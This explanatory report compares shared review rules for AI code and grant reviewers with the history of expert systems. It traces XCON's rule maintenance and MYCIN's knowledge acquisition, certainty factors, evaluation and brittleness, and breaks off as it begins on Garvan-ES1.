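# Crowdsourced Rules for AI Reviewers and the Record of Expert Systems

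## AI reviewers, shared rules and the comparison with expert systems

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that examines a piece of work and reports faults or gives a judgement. Software teams use AI reviewers on proposed code changes, and researchers and funders have tried them on scientific papers and grant applications. People steer them with review rules, which are written instructions on what to check, when to report it and when not to. Most are a sentence or two of ordinary language, and people often share them.

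Expert systems, an older kind of program, also ran on written rules, which their builders gathered from human specialists. Companies and hospitals built many of these systems between the 1970s and the 1990s. Many failed because the rules didn't work for cases nobody had foreseen, cost too much to keep current, or were hard to get from the experts. How far does that record predict the problems of review rules that a community writes and maintains?

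### What an AI reviewer does

A programmer who wants to change a team's code opens a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues inspect before anyone merges it into the main version. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service from the maker of the Claude models that reviews pull requests with several AI agents (language models that can use tools and carry out a task in steps). The agents examine the edits and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step checks every suspected fault against how the code behaves, to filter out false alarms. The service then removes duplicates and comments on the relevant lines, labelling each issue by severity. "Important" means a bug to fix before merging, and "nit" means a minor issue. The review never blocks a merge by itself. It takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

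*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models made useful suggestions on some conference submissions and scored scientific papers for quality. A model can also work through a checklist, for instance by comparing the outcomes a clinical trial reports with those its investigators planned to measure.

Grant applications are messier because the evidence is scattered across forms, budgets and letters. In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) broke the scoring guide of a foundation that funds nonprofit projects into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 single checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities. For each subcriterion, their program collects the relevant parts of the application and asks a model for scores, evidence and recommendations. The score for each criterion is a weighted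 average of its subcriterion scores. An expert then confirms, disputes or edits the draft.

The harm a faulty rule can do depends on how people use the output. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, says in *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* that models organise and summarise submissions, while human experts make every decision. CRANE, a British research network, instead used an AI "triage" to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call. It agreed to redo the review after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

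### How a rule reaches the reviewer

The simplest way to give an AI reviewer rules is to put them in the prompt, the text that a model receives along with the work. Thelwall and colleagues based their prompts on the assessment criteria that UK Research and Innovation, the national funder, publishes for applicants and reviewers. They wrote a short and a long version for each of two research councils and ran each version five times with slightly different wording, because a model can score the same text differently from one run to the next. They kept all six criteria even though they had only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application, so the model had to assess matters, such as the justification of costs, on which it might find almost nothing.

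An instruction file is a text file in a code repository (the shared store of a project's code and its history) that AI tools read as standing guidance, so people don't have to paste the same prompt every time. Anthropic's reviewer reads two such files and gives them different weight. CLAUDE.md holds guidance for all work on the project, and the reviewer treats a new violation of it as a nit. REVIEW.md holds rules for reviews only, and the service copies it word for word into every reviewing agent's instructions, where it overrides the default guidance. Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md for a team that runs a backend service reserves "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or block a rollback. It allows at most five nits per review and requires a check that log lines contain no email addresses. Its "Do not report" list covers machine-generated files and anything that the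 team's automatic checks already catch.

More than one product now reads these files. Qodo, another code review vendor, uses REVIEW.md for the same purpose. GitHub (2026) announced in June that its Copilot reviewer would read AGENTS.md, and added REVIEW.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md in July. A team that wrote a rule for one company's model may therefore find another company's model applying it.

Skills take a third route. A skill is a folder with a main text file, SKILL.md, of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Agent Skills, the documentation site for the format, describes three stages:

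1. At startup the agent loads only the name and short description of each skill.
2. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md.
3. The agent follows the instructions, opening the other files or running the scripts as needed.

This arrangement gives an agent access to many skills without filling up the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. But it can also fail in a way that a prompt can't. If the description reads "use for randomised trials" and a paper uses the term "pilot comparison", the agent may never open the file, even if the rules inside it are good. Largely for this reason, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises skill authors to pay special attention to the name and description.

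People can write their own skills or install other people's from a registry, a public catalogue such as skills.sh. One code-review skill on skills.sh forbids any finding without an authoritative source. It also requires the agent to run extra searches before making claims about certain technologies, including .NET 10, a version of Microsoft's programming platform.

### How an expert system works

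Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined expert systems as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise. They concentrated on systems that hold this knowledge explicitly. This report also uses the term in that narrower sense, to mean a program that reaches specialist conclusions by applying explicit rules obtained from human experts. The full set of rules is called the rule base, and a typical rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this".

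An expert system also has a store of facts about the case and an inference engine that matches the rules against those facts. In the simplest design, the engine finds a rule whose conditions all hold, carries out its conclusion, which often adds a new fact to the store, and then searches again. It stops when no rule would add anything new. Some engines instead work backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. In both designs, all of the system's knowledge of medicine or machinery is in the rules and facts.

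Writing such if-then rules took more care than their form suggests. Bobrow and colleagues give an example from Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper path inside copiers. An engineer could say in one sentence that the idler roller should be more than 1.2 times as wide as the driver roller. Pride needed separate entries for when the constraint applies (only if the idler is wider than 50 mm), whether a design must satisfy it, which measurement it restricts, what comparison to make and what arithmetic to do. A last entry held advice for fixing a design that fails, which was to widen the idler or narrow the driver.

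### One check in two forms

A check on clinical trials shows the difference between this style and a line in a skill. Investigators normally register a trial before it begins, publicly recording what they intend to measure. Unplanned results for a subgroup, such as participants over 65, deserve suspicion because chance alone will produce some. If a treatment does nothing and the investigators test 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

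As a formal rule, the check might look like this:

```
IF    study.design = "randomised trial"
AND   registration.id = study.registration_id
AND   result.type = "subgroup"
AND   result.variable NOT IN registration.planned_subgroups
AND   result.label ≠ "exploratory"
THEN  REPORT "unplanned subgroup result"
      severity = major
```

In a skill, one line would do:

> If a clinical trial reports a result from a subgroup analysis that was not listed in its registration, point this out unless the authors call the analysis exploratory.

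The formal version works only if someone has settled several things beforehand. A person or another program has to extract the planned subgroups from the registration and enter them as facts. If investigators amended the registration during the trial, the rule's author has to decide which version counts. The author also has to decide whether "over 70" matches a plan for "65 and over", because the rule currently compares only the variable, age, and misses the change of cut-off. Authors who write "hypothesis-generating" where the rule expects "exploratory" will get an unintended complaint. If the paper gives no registration number, the second condition fails and the system reports nothing. A missing registration is arguably the worse fault, and it needs a separate rule.

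The line in the skill leaves each of these decisions to the reader. A good methodologist would settle most of them without noticing, and a capable model may do so too. But no one can tell from the line how a given reader will treat the amended registration, and the same model may treat it differently from one run to the next. The formal rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, and an engineer can find the exact condition that produced it.

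Some designs combine fixed rules with a model's judgement. Varapaev and colleagues argue that a scoring guide in prose doesn't ensure that a model checks every item, and that purely rule-based checks are too rigid for expert judgement. Their system fixes the list of checks and the fields of each answer, which makes omissions visible, but leaves the judgement within each field to the model.

### Three failures from the older record

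Brittleness is sharp failure on cases that the rule writers did not foresee. A person at the edge of their competence tends to slow down or ask for help, but an expert system applied its rules as usual or, if none matched, produced nothing. Bobrow and colleagues noted that the typical system of their day concentrated on a single task and often did not record the limits of its own knowledge. In a library of review rules, the subgroup check could fail this way on an adaptive trial, in which the investigators agree in advance to narrow the trial to the patients who respond best. If the registration named no subgroup, the AI reviewer would accuse the investigators of something they had openly planned.

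Maintenance decay is the loss of accuracy in a rule base as the world changes and people fail to correct, merge or remove its rules. A stale rule is one that was right when its author wrote it but no longer matches the facts. Even XCON, a commercially successful expert system that configured orders for computers, was expensive to keep current. Among review rules, the skill with extra searches for .NET 10 is likely to become stale. The searches make sense while models have little information about that version, but once newer models have enough, the searches will only waste time until somebody deletes the rule. A rule base can also decay as conflicting rules accumulate, as when one contributor caps nits at five, another asks for a full list, and both lines stay in the file.

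Elicitation means getting experts to state what they know in a form that a system can use. It has limits because much expertise is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) recounts a deeper objection from Diana Forsythe, who observed and interviewed developers of expert systems. In her account, the developers treated knowledge as a set of universal rules to extract from people, so they often consulted only one expert or a handful. The builders of Pride found that knowledge was spread much more widely. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but couldn't analyse whether these would meet the requirements, while others mostly analysed their colleagues' designs. In a rule library, the limits of elicitation would show in a line such as "check that the sample is large enough", which names the topic but leaves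 out what a statistician knows about it. A library may also fill up with rules on formatting and citations, which are easy to state, and have little on whether the experiment could answer its question.

### Who writes the rules

Some review rules come from the vendor that sells the reviewer. By default, Anthropic's service looks for bugs that would break working software and ignores formatting and missing tests. Each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the reviewer. A vendor can learn from the complaints of many customers, though it knows little about any one customer's code.

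A single team, by contrast, has the advantage of knowing its own code, and the people who write a bad rule also have to put up with its false alarms. Anthropic's training material describes a routine in which a correction goes into CLAUDE.md when a review flags the same mistake for the second time. Because these rules start from actual mistakes, nobody has to recall their expertise on demand, which avoids part of the elicitation problem.

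In an open community, anyone may contribute a rule, and the people who use it have mostly never met its author. Together, the contributors may know far more than any one team. But an author may never hear that a rule misfired in someone else's project, and no one has a duty to fix it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists precision as the strength of skills written by human experts, and slow growth and upkeep as the weakness. Opening a library to everyone could speed up its growth, but it's less obvious that this helps with upkeep.

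A single review can mix all three. The code-review skill on skills.sh first looks for the team's configuration file and applies any rules in it, and the skill runs on a model that a vendor has already instructed. When such a reviewer makes a mistake, the first step is to find out whose rule it followed.

### The question and the test

Seven cases help show how far the older record predicts the problems of shared review rules. Four predate language models: XCON; the medical systems MYCIN and Garvan; hospital rules that check doctors' orders; and volunteer-run rule sets that block advertisements (EasyList) and spam (SpamAssassin). The other three are current: company rule sets for code review, guidelines and community skills for reviewing papers, and public skill registries.

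The test in each case is what failed, why, and whether the cause lay in the rules, the program that reads them or the organisation around them. Suppose a reviewer with the subgroup skill passes a paper with an obvious unplanned subgroup. The rule may be at fault if it exempts anything that authors call exploratory and these authors used the word throughout. The program may be at fault if the agent never loaded the skill, or loaded it and overlooked the result. The organisation may be at fault if users had reported the gap but nobody was responsible for editing the file.

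The prediction depends on why expert systems failed. A language model might remove much of the trouble if they failed mainly because an inference engine could only match conditions literally, but it would not help if nobody had the time or authority to correct the rules. Often the causes overlap. Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes the rules that matter most, and such a file is badly written, hard for the model to follow and evidence that nobody prunes it. In such cases, it helps to ask which of the three problems, if fixed alone, would have prevented the failure.

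## XCON, a successful rule base that was expensive to keep current

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose the parts of a machine, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, out of some 420 that Digital supported. Employees called technical editors checked each order by hand for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where everything went. Technicians then assembled the machine from the editors' diagrams. Digital tried several times to automate the editors' job with conventional software and failed each time, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981).

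John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, visited Digital in December 1978 and proposed an expert system. The manager responsible for the problem wouldn't pay for one, so McDermott offered to build a small prototype first. It took about three months of one person's work, had around 250 rules and could configure simple orders. After a demonstration in April 1979, Digital agreed to support a full version, with a target of getting at least 75% of orders right by the end of September. McDermott called the program R1, and Digital called it XCON.

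That autumn Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which involved finer details than the human editors worked out. Digital began to use the program regularly in January 1980.

### How a rule fires

XCON kept the parts on an order and the layout so far in a shared store of facts. A separate database described every supported component by about eight properties, such as voltage and size. The rules were grouped by subtask, and a rule could fire only while XCON was working on that rule's subtask.

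McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives four of the nine rules for assigning power supplies. All four apply when a module occupies a known position in a cabinet and there is room for its power supply. They differ in what else they require:

| Rule | Further conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No power supply is available | Add one of the right voltage and frequency to the order |
| 2 | A power supply is available | Put it in the cabinet |
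| 6 | The module is a unibus adaptor, and a power supply is available but an H7101 regulator is not | Add an H7101 to the order |
| 7 | The module is a unibus adaptor, and a power supply and an H7101 are both available | Put both in the cabinet |

A unibus adaptor links the computer to many of its peripheral devices, and the adaptor's power supply needs an H7101. Suppose a customer has ordered the adaptor but not the power supply or the H7101.

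1. Rule 1 fires and adds a power supply to the order.
2. The conditions of rules 2 and 6 now hold. Rule 6 covers the more specific case, so it fires first and adds an H7101.
3. Rule 6 no longer applies, but rules 2 and 7 both do. Rule 7 fires and puts the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet.
4. When no other rule in the group applies, a general rule closes the subtask and XCON moves on.

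The engine chose rule 7 over rule 2 by a fixed preference. When one rule matches every fact that another does and at least one more, the engine picks the more specific rule, on the assumption that its author wrote it for this special case.

In a sample of 20 orders, XCON fired rules an average of 1,056 times per order. It rarely had to undo a choice, because its rules were enough to determine an acceptable next move at almost every step. The exception was fitting modules into boxes in the best sequence, which sometimes required trying several arrangements.

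### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott reported the rule counts up to 1980. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, takes the 1982 and 1983 counts from a later paper McDermott wrote with Judith Bachant of Digital. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
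| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is some 3,100 rules, or roughly 60 a week.

New products were only one reason for the growth. XCON gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980. About 100 of them filled gaps that users had found, and most of the others added new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room and following special instructions for customers who ordered many near-identical systems.

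XCON looked almost finished in the spring of 1980. Experts had checked its output for more than 300 orders since the test and accepted all but nine. But from May to December, the people supervising it in the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. This upset many people at Digital, who had expected at least 90% of configurations to be correct. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input and confusion by the person reporting. So only about two-fifths of the reports, covering perhaps 16% of orders, came from wrong or missing rules.

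McDermott's explanation was that XCON had still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The 20-order sample is consistent with this, since about a third of the rules never fired in it. Even a perfect result would have left those rules untested.

One complaint, from a plant manager in July 1980, was about how XCON handled incomplete orders, not about a wrong rule. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the plants normally assembled whatever they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't build from XCON's diagrams. McDermott and two Digital employees then had the program configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing. The repair took less than a month of one person's work, but nobody could have found the problem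 by checking the rules against what the experts knew about computers.

### Why changes grew harder

By 1987 XCON performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues reported that the system was becoming harder to change. The power-supply rules show how this can happen even when each rule is easy to read.

Suppose Digital replaces the H7101 with a new regulator, and a maintainer updates rule 7 but overlooks rule 6. Rule 6 still adds an H7101 to the order. Rule 7 can't fire, because it now requires a regulator that no rule has added. Rule 2 accepts any module, so it fires instead and installs the power supply without a regulator. The order now contains an obsolete regulator that XCON hasn't placed anywhere, and XCON gives no error message. Rules 6 and 7 interact only through the facts that one adds and the other tests, so the maintainer has to find every rule that involves those facts.

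Deleting a rule can do as much damage. On its own, rule 2 allows a bare power supply for any module, which is wrong for a unibus adaptor. This normally does no harm because rule 7 fires first. If a maintainer removed rule 7 as a near-duplicate, rule 2 would start applying to unibus adaptors. The maintainer couldn't see this from the text of either rule, because it depends on the engine's preference for special cases.

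The rule base also contained little explanation of what its parts were for. In 1980 XCON used 84 subtask names, and McDermott notes that each was just a symbol with no description. Anyone who wanted to know why a rule had a certain condition would probably have had to ask the person who added it.

Repairs made the rule base more tangled. McDermott often fixed a mistake by copying the faulty rule and adding a condition for the exception, a kind of repair that also matters in the medical systems MYCIN and Garvan. This worked well at first, since side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask, which had about eight rules on average. But in 1981 McDermott wrote that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. The 1980 rewrite, in a newer version of the same rule language, had taken four people a total of about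 four months, longer than McDermott expected. It cut the number of rules by a third even though the new program could do more. McDermott already suspected that one rewrite wouldn't be enough.

### RIME

Digital responded with RIME, a new rule-based language, and used it to write a successor called XCON-in-RIME. RIME stands for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In the power supply example, this would mean recording that rule 7 overrides rule 2, so that a maintainer doesn't have to infer it from the number of matching facts.

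Digital's developers also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. They did this partly because the full rule base had become too complex for one person to maintain (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*).

Developers were still writing XCON-in-RIME when Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it would be easier to maintain than the original. They could therefore evaluate RIME's potential, but couldn't measure how much work years of product changes would take in the new language. Bachant, one of the three authors, worked at Digital.

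### How much of the work was unavoidable

Digital would have kept releasing new computers whatever rule language XCON used. Wright and colleagues' experience with PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T, helps to separate the two sources of work. PROSE kept its product knowledge in one place, in a language that checked for contradictions. For a shelf with seven slots, for example, one constraint limited the number of circuit packs of one type to seven minus the number of another type. Product experts could read such entries with a little help, and the developers found maintenance straightforward.

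Yet the knowledge about some AT&T products changed almost as fast as the knowledge in XCON. Wright and colleagues cite a Digital estimate that 40 to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. (Soloway and colleagues' figure of about half is for rules.) So XCON's high rate of change probably came mostly from the products. A better structure would have made each change easier and safer, but the maintainers would still have had to make it on the product designers' schedule.

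The 1980 rewrite gives a rough idea of what poor structure added. McDermott's team removed about 300 of the 750 rules:

- About 100 tested whether XCON had reached a goal, which turned out to be unnecessary.
- About 50 fetched component data that the newer language could handle with fewer steps.
- About 150 disappeared when the team merged duplicates, wrote more general rules and simplified the method.

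On this count, about 40% of the rules existed because of how people had built the program rather than because Digital's computers required them. That share may not apply to the 6,200 rules of 1987, which had a different history, but it shows that a rule base can accumulate many surplus rules in its first year, even with its original author in charge.

### Why Digital kept paying

XCON seems to have saved much more than it cost to maintain. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and gives an estimated saving of $25 million a year. That is about $2 million for each of the 12 posts in the original support group, which consisted of a manager, five people for the rules, three for the component data and three for the way other departments used the program. The organisation around XCON grew later,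 but even if the estimate is several times too high, the saving could still cover a much larger group.

Digital needed trained people as well as money to maintain XCON. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside the company, Polit calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most members of Digital's group were engineers with no background in AI, and none knew the rule language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train maintainers for its expert systems.

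The task also suited a rule-based program. Digital had considered starting with its PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thought that Digital would probably never have adopted the program if it had started there. The program started instead with the VAX-11/780, whose constraints were specific enough for an expert to look at a diagram and say what was wrong with it. Few rules for judging a scientific paper can be checked so clearly.

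### What became of other commercial systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to collect detailed information on an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, point out that the catalogued systems had started out as reported successes. Survival among all the systems that companies attempted was presumably lower.

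In Gill's analysis, the most important reasons so many systems were short-lived appeared to be managerial: users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep the developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not seem to explain the systems' short lives.

These findings count against the view that commercial expert systems fell out of use mainly because rules were a poor way to represent knowledge. But the managerial reasons partly depended on the state of the rules. Losing a developer does much more damage when nobody else can understand the rule base, and a handover is more likely to fail when only their author knows the reasons for the rules. A survey could record either case as a staffing problem, even though clearer rules might have saved the system.

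Nurminen and colleagues, who helped build eight expert systems at Nokia, describe two whose rules fell out of use for different reasons. DXCON configured telephone exchanges, roughly as XCON configured computers, and was used for several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it around 1997 because its fixed telephone exchange business had become less important. RFT was a design tool for mobile phone circuits, meant to collect design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced ones could use them. The developers built a prototype fairly easily, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem, and only its graphical interface stayed in use.

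## MYCIN and the Garvan thyroid system, and getting rules out of experts

XCON configured computers that people had designed, so someone at Digital could usually say how the parts fitted together. Doctors work on a body that nobody designed, and they often disagree about what a set of symptoms means. Two medical systems show how hard it is to turn their expertise into rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and for meningitis, an infection around the brain. Garvan-ES1, built at the Garvan Institute in Sydney in the 1980s, added written interpretations to thyroid test results.

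### How MYCIN's builders obtained the rules

Edward Shortliffe, a Stanford medical student who had taken a course in AI, worked with two doctors, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The doctors stated some rules at each meeting, and Shortliffe soon had a working prototype that showed them the consequences of those rules, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. The group had first considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked facts, but it chose rules partly because Cohen and Axline could follow a chain of them and criticise it.

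The work later settled into a cycle, which *Knowledge Engineering* describes. In this cycle, a programmer called the "knowledge engineer" interviews experts and turns their answers into rules.

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the rule base and reruns old cases.
3. If an old case now comes out wrong, the two discuss it and start again.
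4. Otherwise the expert tries new cases until one goes wrong, and that case starts the next round.

This was slow because the engineer knew little medicine, the doctor knew little about the program, and the words a specialist uses with a novice are often too imprecise to use in a rule. People who built expert systems came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because getting knowledge out of experts limited how fast they could build a system.

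The Stanford group tried to remove the engineer from the cycle with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped doctors correct MYCIN directly. *Knowledge Based Systems*, a set of university course notes, reproduces a session in which MYCIN has named the bacterium Pseudomonas as a possible cause and the doctor objects. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible. The doctor says that the rule is correct but shouldn't have applied, because the organism belongs to a family that MYCIN failed to identify. No existing rule would have identified the family, so TEIRESIAS prompts the doctor for a new one, which has to fit this patient and be true in general.

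The infectious disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN group's 1984 book, says that attempts to do without knowledge engineers were largely unsuccessful. It also says that the group had no tool for reaching agreement between experts who used different concepts. Their best solution was to appoint one person as "czar" of the rule base, responsible for keeping it consistent.

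### How certainty factors combine

Cohen and Axline usually said that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion, and rarely that it proved one. MYCIN therefore gave most conclusions a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expert was supposed to say how much more strongly one should believe the conclusion after learning that the rule's conditions hold.

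Take two rules that both point to Bacteroides, a bacterium that lives in the gut:

- If the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, conclude Bacteroides with certainty 0.7.
- If the organism is a rod, is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, conclude Bacteroides with certainty 0.9.

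Suppose everything is certain except the route through the gut, which the doctor rates at 0.6.

1. A rule is only as strong as its weakest condition, so the first contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
2. The second contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
3. Two positive factors X and Y combine as X + Y(1 − X). Here that gives 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.58 = 0.733.
4. If a third rule counts against Bacteroides with a factor of −0.3, the result is (0.733 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.62.

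The formula in the last step was introduced to fix a flaw in an earlier one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN originally subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one contrary rule could cancel all the favourable ones. The revised formula gives a result above 0.99 for the same evidence.

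The repair didn't fix another flaw in the example. Both rules rely on the same guess about the gut, so the program counts that guess twice. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital criticised the method's restrictive independence assumptions. Shortliffe himself later argued, with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that belief networks overcome many of the method's limitations by representing the same sort of links in proper probability theory.

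To test how much the exact numbers mattered, two members of the group, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded every certainty factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. Even when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment changed in only three cases, probably because one drug often covers many organisms.

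The effect of adding a weak rule, however, depended on which other weak rules were already there. Two rules of 0.1 for the same organism combine to 0.19, which MYCIN ignored, but a third brings the total to 0.27, which it counted. Victor Yu, the doctor who wrote the meningitis rules, used many small factors like these and kept to a consistent private scale. In a 1976 email, Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. The group had assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly to decide on a number.

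### The blinded evaluation

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with human prescribers. A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatments the patients had actually received to the comparison.

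Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings together.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
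|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford faculty, average of five | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, narrowly ahead of the best faculty member's 50. It is safer to conclude that it performed about as well as the Stanford specialists, which was already remarkable. The expert evaluators rejected over 40% of the faculty's prescriptions, which suggests that experts often disagreed about treatment. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many evaluators wanted two drugs, or a different pair.

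Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample, though they had also tested the program on several hundred others. For the question of brittleness, it matters more that every patient had infectious meningitis, so the study couldn't show how MYCIN would do on cases at the edge of its field.

### Why doctors did not use it

The group had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped developing the infection rules in 1978. The reasons it gives in *Major Lessons from This Work* have little to do with the quality of MYCIN's advice.

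In a MYCIN consultation, the doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. The doctor couldn't enter an important fact until the relevant question came up, and phoning a specialist was easier. MYCIN also ran only on expensive research computers, and it covered too narrow a range of infections to justify buying one. The doctors the group met every day worked in a teaching hospital and either didn't need help with antibiotics or didn't want it. Funding was another obstacle because medical agencies expected a finished product, while the agencies that kept paying were interested in the AI.

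The group concluded that it had been naive to think a proven need and a proven program would be enough. Gill similarly found that when commercial systems were abandoned, the reasons were mostly managerial. Better rules would not have put MYCIN on the wards, although a wider rule base might have made the cost easier to defend.

### Patients outside the field

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called expert systems brittle and used MYCIN to illustrate. He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually don't detect their own limitations.

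In McCarthy's example, a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then without urgent treatment for the diarrhoea. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs but none for death, so no rule could compare how fast the treatment worked with how fast the disease killed. The program also didn't check whether gut infections were within its scope.

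On another occasion McCarthy entered into MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which spared doctors some pointless questions. But it had no rule connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy, and its inference engine couldn't supply the connection. An engineer could add the missing rule in a few minutes, but that would only fix the problem for amniotic fluid.

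MYCIN did have one check for cases outside its knowledge. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that was not on its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". But this crude check covered only vocabulary, and the cholera case passed it because the word was in MYCIN's vocabulary. McCarthy allowed that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for advice on it. MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked, so its safety depended partly on who was using it.

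### The reasons that the rules left out

Clancey found a different gap when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules were good enough to diagnose infections but, contrary to what the group had assumed, not good enough to teach from. When a doctor reasons from A to B through two intermediate steps that nobody can observe at the bedside, a rule that goes straight from A to B works just as well for treating patients, but a student has to memorise it as an isolated fact.

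One of Clancey's examples was a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The rule includes only the drug and the child's age, not the reason, which is that the drug can accumulate in growing teeth and stain them permanently. Only someone who knows the reason can tell whether to keep, narrow or override the rule if a chemist develops a related drug that doesn't stain teeth, or if a child has an infection so dangerous that stained teeth hardly matter.

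Some conditions had no medical purpose. In another of Clancey's examples, a rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was an adult so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. A maintainer who mistook the age limit for a medical finding might keep it in a new rule where it made no sense.

MYCIN could store each rule's author, date, justification and references, but the program treated these only as text to print. Bobrow and colleagues classed it as a "shallow" system because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. Its explanation feature could list the rules behind a conclusion, but not the reasons they were true. Clancey later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, with help from another doctor.

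### What happened to Garvan-ES1

Garvan-ES1 avoided MYCIN's worst practical problem, which was that someone had to answer the system's questions. It took its data from the laboratory and printed its comment on the report that doctors already received. It went into routine use in 1984, and its builders could watch what happened to a working rule base over several years.

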